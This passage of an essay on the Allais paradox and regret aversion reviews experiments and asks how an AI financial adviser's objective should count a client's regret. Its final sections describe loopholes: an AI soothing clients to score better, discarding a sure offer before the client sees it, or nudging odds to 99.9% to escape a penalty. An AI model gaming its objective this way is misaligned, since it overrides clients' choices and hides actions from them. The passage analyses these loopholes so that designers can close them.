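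Who gets the chance to revise matters even more. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had accepted an axiom and then broken it, which leaves out anyone who disliked the axiom from the start. When Herweg and colleagues applied the same restriction to their own data, the share of clear cases that were intentional fell from 45% to 13% for dominance and from 91% to 63% for branch independence. Asking only people who already agree with Savage gives a misleading answer about everyone else, so Herweg and colleagues' wider rule is fairer to people like Markowitz, who would presumably have declined the assistant in the first place.

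The lotteries differed too. In one of Nielsen and Rehbeck's dominance questions, the first lottery pays $2 with 10% probability, $16 with 5% and $19 with 85%. The second pays $2 with 5%, $3 with 5% and $19 with 90%. The second is better, but someone who compares them line by line sees $16 against $3 and may pick the first. Herweg and colleagues compare such questions to optical illusions. In their own questions, the sight of a large missed prize gives people a possible reason to break the axiom.

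People in Bonn stood by their violations of three of the axioms about as often when they couldn't see what they had missed. Herweg and colleagues showed another 112 people the same lotteries as plain lists of prizes and probabilities. Nobody chose L2 over L1 in that format, because anyone could see that L1 was better. For the other three axioms, the intentional share of clear cases was 83% for transitivity, 71% for consistency and 87% for branch independence, compared with 73%, 75% and 91% in the main experiment.

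This weakens the case for reading the Bonn results as a defence of regret. People stood by their choices about as firmly when the display hid the regret as when it showed it. Showing the missed prizes raised the share of participants who took L2 at least once across two such questions from none to about half, so regret may well explain those choices. But when people reconsidered them, more reversed their choices than stood by them.

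### Why someone might leave a choice alone

People who don't revise a choice may endorse it, but they may also have misunderstood the problem, be too stubborn to admit a mistake, or want to leave. Some of Herweg and colleagues' results show how common these other reasons can be. In the plain format, each of their consistency tests asked people to make the same choice twice. Still, 27% of people answered differently the second time at least once, and in 71% of the clear cases they stood by the difference. It is hard to see why someone would want one lottery on the first screen and the other on the second. Perhaps they found the two about equally good, or liked some variety, but they were not defending a considered objection to the axiom.

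Nielsen and Rehbeck's dominance questions raise a similar doubt. Few people could have wanted the worse lottery once they understood it. Yet in the 194 conflicts between participants' lottery choices and the dominance axiom, participants changed their choices to fit the axiom only 29% of the time and changed nothing 49% of the time. If so many people fail to correct what is almost certainly an error, we can't assume that those who keep the Allais choices have good reasons to.

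In the Bonn experiment, a violation could also count as intentional if a person turned down the assistant at the start, broke the axiom and then clicked through the last screens without changing anything. In about 29% of the intentional cases, people had accepted an assistant and later dropped it, which took some thought or at least some effort. The other 71% had declined it from the beginning. Some of them surely broke the axiom on purpose, but the data can't distinguish them from participants who were just bored.

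Bayle and colleagues face the same difficulty. They interpret persistent violations of the independence axiom as a rejection of it, but they also suggest that people may fail to recognize a violation because the axiom is complicated. An AI should leave the choice alone if the client rejects the axiom, but if the client hasn't understood the problem, the AI should explain it better before doing anything else.

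Esponda and Vespa (2023), in *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, tested one way of explaining it better. They gave 1,164 subjects five classic problems and told some of them to assume that an event had happened that made their choice matter. The client in the running example would be asked, "Suppose the ticket is between 1 and 11. Which option do you want?" In four of the five problems, this roughly halved the number of people who broke the usual principles. In the fifth, the version of the Allais paradox used in the running example, about as many people moved into the pattern as out of it.

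So difficulty imagining the relevant tickets does not explain the Allais choices on average. It may still explain some individual choices, since the new question changed many people's answers, some in each direction. An AI could easily ask a client both versions of the question. If the answers differ, the client has something to think about, and if they agree, the AI has less reason to suspect a misunderstanding.

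### Reflection over several weeks

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020), Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball asked 596 Cornell University students how they would invest for retirement, using imaginary sums and simple probabilities. The researchers split the independence axiom into six easier parts and tested each by presenting the same choice in different ways. When two answers conflicted, the students saw both together and could say whether it made sense to choose differently. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students came back and repeated the procedure.

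The students who came back had started with inconsistent answers in 22.4% of the cases where inconsistency was possible. By the end of the second visit, the figure was 8.4%. When Benjamin and colleagues offered them the chance to revise their answers, they did so 46% of the time if the answers conflicted but only 1.9% of the time if they already agreed, so they were not changing answers just because someone had asked. This is better evidence for Savage's view than a single revision on the same afternoon, although the students may still have guessed that the researchers wanted consistency.

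The one exception to this improvement was an axiom that Benjamin and colleagues call "Irrelevance of Background Counterfactuals", which concerns whether people's choices should ignore what might have been. Inconsistencies of this kind did not decline in either session. Benjamin and colleagues describe the exception as "related to regret" in an early summary of the study, but their revised version refers instead to a counterfactual reference point. The revised wording is more cautious, because people can compare their lives with what might have been without feeling regret.

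This is the strongest sign in these experiments that something close to regret aversion survives reflection. The same students gave up most of their other inconsistencies, so laziness and stubbornness can't easily explain why they kept this one. But nobody lost any money, and twenty-year-olds imagining their retirement may misjudge what would bother them then.

### Asking about regret itself

None of the experiments on arguments and axioms included the most important question for an AI's objective, whether people want their regret to count. Herweg and colleagues came closest to measuring regret. After the main experiment, they asked people how much they would regret forgetting to hand in a lottery ticket with the winning numbers, or shooting a penalty to the side where the goalkeeper dived. They used the answers as a statistical control and did not report whether people who expected more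 regret were more likely to stand by their choices.

They also offered a choice between €5 for certain and a 4% chance of €80, and asked how strongly people wanted to avoid seeing the result of the option they had rejected. An AI could ask a client a similar question about 1A and 1B to help distinguish regret from a misreading of the odds.

The experimental averages don't let designers skip such questions, because they fall on both sides of the one-in-five threshold for making the sure million the default. In the experiment with 147 people, 12% made the Allais choices both before and after reading the case against them, and 34% made them at the end, after some of the others had read the case in favour. In Bonn, 24% stood by breaking branch independence.

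The studies also measure whether people follow the axioms, not whether they stand by their regret aversion. Some people keep the Allais pattern without feeling regret, and some regretful people take the safe option every time and so never break an axiom. The prizes were also small. Missing €30 in a laboratory is a poor guide to how someone would feel about losing a million dollars, and people who gladly follow an axiom for small sums might refuse to do so for a fortune. If a client has read both arguments, understands that the risk is 1% and still wants the sure million, the AI learns more about this client from that choice than from any of the averages.

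## Is the preference about the feeling or about the facts?

Two clients who understand the odds may both refuse 1B because they would "regret" losing, but mean different things by it. One wants to avoid the pain that would follow ticket 1. The other objects to having thrown away a sure million, and would mind it even without feeling bad. An AI should treat them differently. Evidence that people soon get over such losses gives the first client a reason to reconsider, but it is irrelevant to the second client's objection. If the AI hid the loss, it would spare the first client the pain, but the second client would still have thrown away a sure million.

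### A gamble whose result the person never learns

One can test whether a preference is about the feeling or the facts by keeping the possible outcomes the same but never telling the person which one occurred. In one version, raised in online discussions of the Allais paradox, the money goes to a charity the person values, and they never find out how much it received. People can't regret a result they never learn, so those who care only about the feeling should now ignore regret when they choose. Anyone who still prefers 1A and 2B must have a reason other than avoiding that feeling.

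Choosing for a charity also changes how much the larger prize is worth. The client in the running example values five million dollars at only 1.3 times as much as one million, but for a charity it may do nearly five times as much good. If the figure rises from 1.3 to 4.5, 1B scores 1.34, and a penalty of 10 for the bare fact of having declined a sure million lowers that only to 1.24. So even a person who minds the fact itself would gamble on the charity's behalf.

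For a cleaner test that still involves the client's own money, the AI could ask, "Suppose that right after choosing you will forget that anyone offered you anything. Would you still want the sure million?" If ticket 1 came up, the client would carry on with their usual bank balance, without knowing they had lost anything. A client who cares only about the feeling should answer that they would gamble.

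Many clients probably mind both the fact and the feeling. Suppose that 4 of the 10 units are for the fact and 6 for the feeling. Forgetting removes the 6, which leaves 1B at 0.98, and the client still refuses it. So a refusal can show that the fact counts for more than 2 units, but not that the feeling doesn't matter. Even the conclusion about the fact may be wrong, because the client could also be weighing the worst result heavily, as Buchak's theory allows, or misjudging the 1%. People may also feel a pang when they imagine losing a million dollars and base their answer on it, although forgetting would spare them that feeling. The AI therefore learns more from a client who switches to the gamble than from one who doesn't.

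### Caring about what would have happened

It may seem odd for people to care about an option they didn't take, apart from how it makes them feel. In 1952, the economist Paul Samuelson defended the independence axiom by pointing out that a coin can't land both heads and tails, so what people would get if it lands tails shouldn't affect what they want if it lands heads. Broome later asked how something that never happens could affect the value of something that does.

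*Counterfactual Desirability* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2015) describes a case in which the preference is plainly about the facts. A hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally and have an equal right to it. Most people think it is better to toss a coin than to just give the kidney to one of them. The patient who misses out will die either way, but after a coin toss it is at least true that they could have lived. Regret can't explain this preference, since the dead patient feels nothing.

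If the only results are "Ann gets it" and "Bob gets it", expected utility theory can't represent a preference for tossing a coin over choosing either result directly. The value of the coin toss is the average of the two results, and an average can't be higher than both. Buchak's theory can't represent the preference either, because a gamble is never worth more than its best prize under that theory. Bradley and Stefánsson count this against her account of the Allais choices, since they think both puzzles come from caring about what might have been.

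Their own solution builds on the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which an option's value is the probability-weighted average of the values of its possible outcomes. They describe each outcome by both what happens and what would have happened under other conditions. For example, "Ann gets the kidney, and Bob would have got it if the coin had landed the other way" might have a value of 1.2, and "Ann gets it, and would have got it however the coin landed" a value of 1. If the matching outcomes for Bob have the same values, tossing the coin is worth 1.2 and giving the kidney to either patient outright is worth 1.

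The lottery works the same way. "Nothing, and a million if I had chosen otherwise" gets −10, while "nothing, and nothing if I had chosen otherwise" gets 0. The score of 1B is again 0.92, but the description no longer mentions a feeling.

Bradley and Stefánsson think their explanation improves on Broome's approach of adding "with regret" or "fairly" to the description of a result. Such a label doesn't explain why a coin toss makes the result fair, and using a different label for each puzzle hides what the puzzles have in common. They admit that their explanation is only partial, because it leaves out why people care about what could have been.

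That gap matters for an AI, because Bradley and Stefánsson themselves explain the Allais choices by felt regret. Their method can represent a client who minds the fact itself, but it doesn't show that there are many such clients. The kidney case shows only that it can make sense to care about what could have been, apart from any feeling about it. Fairness to a dying patient is also a weightier reason than dislike of having passed up some money. Still, most people would prefer that their spouse not deceive them for years, even if they would never find out, so a preference can be about the facts of one's own life and still deserve respect.

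Statisticians have recently taken up the same idea. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) assigns utilities to everything that could have happened under each option, instead of only to what did happen, and resolves the Allais paradox that way. But a blogger who posted the abstract on a Columbia University statistics site saw no appeal in such utilities and had never thought regret made sense as a concept in decision theory.

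### Choosing when one will find out

If people care only about the facts, their choices shouldn't depend on whether they will learn what the rejected option paid. The psychologist Marcel Zeelenberg and several colleagues tested this with choices between gambles in *Consequences of regret aversion* (1996). A follow-up with Jane Beattie, *Consequences of Regret Aversion-2* (1997), used investments and a bargaining game in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse. People chose differently when they expected to learn what they had passed up, and sometimes took more risk. Zeelenberg reviewed this research in *Anticipated regret, expected feedback and behavioral decision making* (1999) and called the influence of expected feedback profound.

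The best-known example from outside the laboratory is the Dutch Postcode Lottery, in which a person's postcode is their ticket number. When the organizers draw a postcode, everyone there who bought a ticket wins, and everyone who didn't can see what they missed. In the State Lottery, people who don't play have no ticket number, so they never learn whether they would have won. Zeelenberg and Rik Pieters compared the two lotteries in *Consequences of regret aversion in real life* (2004). People expected more regret over not playing the Postcode Lottery, but only if they would hear that their neighbours had won. The two lotteries did not differ in how much envy or jealousy they provoked. In a survey of 400 players, half from each lottery, expected regret influenced the decision to play the Postcode Lottery but not the State Lottery.

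This is good evidence that feedback creates regret that people take into account, but it doesn't cleanly separate the feeling from the facts. Someone who skips the Postcode Lottery may have missed a prize, whether or not they hear about it. Someone who skips the State Lottery never had a number, so there may be no fact about whether they would have won. The two lotteries therefore differ in the facts as well as in what people learn. The survey also compared different people, who had each already chosen a lottery.

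Experiments in which people can swap one lottery ticket for another come closer to testing whether people care about the feeling or the facts. According to a summary by Freakonomics, many people refused to swap even for a bonus, but more agreed if their ticket was in a sealed envelope. The envelope prevents people from finding out that they gave away a winning ticket, but doesn't change the chance that they did. Those who agreed to swap because of the envelope were apparently avoiding regret, unless a ticket they couldn't see seemed less like theirs. Those who still refused may have minded giving away a winning ticket even if they never found out, or may not have wanted the bother of swapping.

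In these lotteries, unlike in 1B, regret pushes people towards gambling. Suppose a €10 ticket gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of €50,000, making it worth €5 on average. If learning of a missed win would feel as bad as losing €60,000, not playing carries expected regret equivalent to losing €6. An AI that counts this regret buys the ticket, because losing €5 on average is better than losing €6. It would turn down the same ticket if people never learned what they had missed. A seller can therefore get such an AI to buy a poor bet by ensuring that the AI's client will hear the result.

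### How robust the effect is

More recent work gives reasons for caution about the size and reliability of the feedback effect. Araujo, Imas and Wilson (2024), in *Limits on Regret as a Tool for Incentive Design*, ran 30 lottery draws with students at the University of Pittsburgh. A ticket had three numbers between 1 and 50, and paid between $2.50 and $250 depending on how many matched the three balls the experimenter drew. It was worth 61 cents on average. Some students had a printed ticket on their desk throughout, so they always knew whether they would have won. Others received numbers only if they entered the draw.

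When students had to set one price for all 30 draws, those with a printed ticket valued each entry at 64.5% of its average winnings, compared with 58.5% for the others. The difference, about four cents, was not statistically significant. When students could change their price after every draw, the difference reversed. In the first round, those with a printed ticket valued the lottery at 81.3% of its average winnings and the others at 92.3%. Araujo and colleagues suggest that the students without a ticket entered partly to learn how the lottery worked, which the rest could learn by watching without entering. A larger online version found no effect of feedback.

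A small effect of feedback does not show that people care about the facts instead. Feedback might not affect someone who minded missing a prize whether or not they knew about it, but it also would not affect someone who felt no regret. The stakes were also tiny, and few people would feel strong regret over $2.50. But the results make it unsafe to apply an estimate of regret from one kind of choice to another. The effect reversed when people made many similar choices in a row, as an AI that manages someone's money does.

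Regret also seems to depend on how the options are presented. Herweg and colleagues cite experiments from the early 1990s in which choices that fit regret theory became much rarer when the options were described in words instead of shown side by side in a table. A 1992 study by Loomes and others used a table to present an earlier version of the choice between L1 and L2, and 42% of 90 people chose L2, the worse lottery.

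Herweg and colleagues tested the effect of the layout again in their study of whether people stand by their violations of the axioms. In the main experiment, 122 people saw a table with a column for each range of tickets, and 115 saw a written list that gave the ticket numbers for each prize. The two groups did not differ systematically in their first choices or their revisions, though a modest difference could have gone unnoticed in groups of this size. A careful reader could still work out from the written list what they might miss out on, which they could not do from the plain lists of prizes and probabilities with which nobody chose L2. So people's choices may depend more on what they can work out than on how the page looks.

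A preference that appears only when a table draws attention to it may not be superficial, because people may have learned something from the table. People who haven't noticed what they could miss can't anticipate regretting it, but they may still regret it when they see the ticket. The layout probably matters less for 1A and 1B than for most pairs, since people can see without a table that losing 1B means missing a million dollars they could have had for certain.

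### Whether people forecast regret correctly

A client who cares about the feeling is relying on a forecast that can be wrong. In 2004 the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues reported four studies of such forecasts in *Looking forward to looking backward*. Subway riders expected to feel much worse about just missing a train than about missing it by a wide margin, but riders who had just missed one felt little worse than riders who had clearly missed theirs. Students made the same mistake about nearly winning a contest. Gilbert and colleagues suggested that people are better at avoiding self-blame than they realize, and that those who pay to avoid regret may be buying "emotional insurance that they do not actually need".

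Fernandez-Duque and Landers (2008), in *Feeling more regret than I would have imagined*, found the opposite. They noted that the losers in Gilbert's contest had been promised a consolation prize, a decal worth about a dollar, and had reported their feelings three minutes after losing. That may have been enough for them to accept losing. In the new study, students ordered household products by price in two different ways and chose one of the two orders, hoping to win $10, with no consolation prize. Some then learned that the order they had rejected was the right one, and marked their regret on a 225 mm line. Their marks averaged 146 mm, while students who only imagined the same result averaged 104 mm.

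Those who had actually lost were also more cautious afterwards. In a card game where one more card could win them a dollar or wipe out their winnings, 78% declined the card, compared with 33% of those who had imagined losing. But each group had fewer than 20 people, and Fernandez-Duque and Landers left out 12 who lost but didn't fully believe what the experimenters told them. Those 12 reported less regret, and including them would lower the average from 146 mm to about 125 mm. The study is a good reason to doubt that people always overestimate regret, but it isn't strong evidence that they usually underestimate it.

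Other findings are also mixed. In *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect* (2007), Nick Sevdalis and Nigel Harvey found that people who failed at a negotiation felt less regret than they had predicted, while students who got better marks than they expected felt slightly more. Sevdalis and Harvey still advised people to discount the regret they anticipate. Fernandez-Duque and Landers review earlier work which found that people overestimate how much they will regret refusing good advice and underestimate how much they will regret following bad advice. A client who takes 1B because an AI recommended it, and then loses, may therefore feel worse than they expected.

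Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, had 209 people forecast each evening how they would feel the next day. Their forecasts of negative feelings such as sadness and anxiety averaged 29.5 on a scale from 0 to 100. Their ratings of those feelings at the end of each day also averaged 29.5, but the ratings they gave during the day averaged only 23.7. So their forecasts were accurate on average if we trust their memory of the day, but too negative if we trust their reports at the time. People who forecast worse feelings than others also tended to feel worse, so even an exaggerated forecast contains information. Moeck and colleagues did not ask about regret, and none of these studies followed anyone who had lost a million dollars.

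### Correcting a forecast and discounting a feeling

If a client expects to be miserable for years, an AI that tells them it will probably be weeks is informing them and letting them decide again. But if the AI accepts the client's forecast and gives the misery less weight than the client does, it is overriding what the client cares about.

Sevdalis and Harvey's advice to discount regret is sensible for people who apply it to themselves, since they can stop if it doesn't seem to fit. An AI that applied the same discount to everyone would correct some clients and override others. Suppose every client forecasts a regret of 10, and the AI reduces it to 1.5 because that is what most people turn out to feel. It then scores 1B at 1.005 and gambles for all of them. Each client who really would feel only 1.5 gains 0.005, and each client who really would feel 10 loses 0.08, so the policy does more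 good than harm only if more than 16 clients out of 17 exaggerate by that much. The evidence on forecasts is far too weak to show that so many do.

Telling clients about the evidence avoids most of this problem, because those who know they recover slowly can say so. It also helps show whether their preference is about the feeling or the facts. A client who answers, "I'm sure I'd get over it, but I still don't want to have thrown a million dollars away" has accepted the corrected forecast and kept the preference, so the AI has no false belief left to correct.

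### Counting the fact instead of the feeling

A designer who worries that an AI will manage its clients' feelings could leave feelings out of the outcome description and include the fact this second sort of client cares about, "won nothing after declining a sure million", with a fixed penalty of 10. Anyone with a record of the offers and the winning ticket can check this fact. Zaffalon, Antonucci and Szehr (2023), in *Solving the Allais Paradox by Counterfactual Harm*, explain the popular choices with a similar idea, the harm of ending up worse off than one would have been otherwise.

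The table compares this description with one that counts felt regret and rewards the AI for reducing it. As before, soothing the client cuts their regret from 10 to 1 at a cost of 0.005.

| | Felt regret | Fact of having declined the sure million |
|---|---|---|
| Take the sure million | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gamble | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Gamble and soothe the client | 1.005 | 0.915 |
| Remove the sure million unseen, then gamble | 1.02 | 1.02 |

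With the fact on the list, the AI gains nothing by soothing the client, so it takes the sure million. The designer also doesn't have to measure anyone's mood. For a client who minds having thrown away a sure thing, this accurately describes what they want, provided 10 is about right for them.

The AI's scoring is inaccurate for a client who minds only the feeling of regret. If they would never find out what happened, the gamble is worth 1.02 to them and the sure million is worth 1, but the AI scores the gamble at 0.92 and refuses it. The error can also be larger than 0.02. Suppose the client will see the winning ticket whatever the AI does, and learning they had missed five million dollars would lower their utility by 1.5. The sure million is then worth only 0.85 to them, and the gamble 0.92. The AI still takes the sure million because it doesn't count regret over the missed five million.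 Adjusting the penalty of 10 can't fix this in general, since what this client minds depends on what they find out.

The last row of the table is more worrying. An AI that collects offers for a client often controls which ones the client sees. It could turn down the sure million, or let the offer lapse, before telling the client. By the time anyone chooses, no sure million is available, so the penalized fact never comes about and the gamble scores 1.02 again. The client who most wanted to keep the sure million has lost it without being asked. Counting felt regret has the same loophole, but only if the client never hears about the offer, whereas with the fact-based description the AI could show the client the whole record and keep its score.

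The obvious fix is to set the list of options before the AI acts, so that discarding the million counts as declining it. The gamble then scores 0.92 however the AI changes the options afterward. But an AI that searches for offers can also avoid asking for one that would lower the gamble's score. The designer would have to include the offers a competent adviser would have found, and someone would have to judge which those are.

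The word "sure" creates another loophole. If the AI can arrange for the safe option to pay with a probability of 99.9% instead of 100%, nobody who turns it down has declined a sure million, so the penalty no longer applies. A designer could drop the word and apply the penalty whenever the client gets nothing but would have got a million from the other option. That is closer to how Bradley and Stefánsson describe results. But when the same ticket determines the result of both options, this rule also penalizes ticket 1 in the second pair, so the AI picks 2A, just as it did when it counted regret there. Most people prefer 2B, and neither option in that pair guarantees a million.

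A graded penalty does better. The designer could multiply the 10 by the square of the probability that the declined option would pay. The penalty is then almost 10 for declining a 99.9% chance and about 0.12 for declining the 11% chance in 2A. 2B therefore scores higher than 2A, by 0.129 to 0.11. The square is an arbitrary choice, however. If a client has said only that they hate to throw away a sure thing, the AI would also have to ask how they feel about throwing away a 90% chance.
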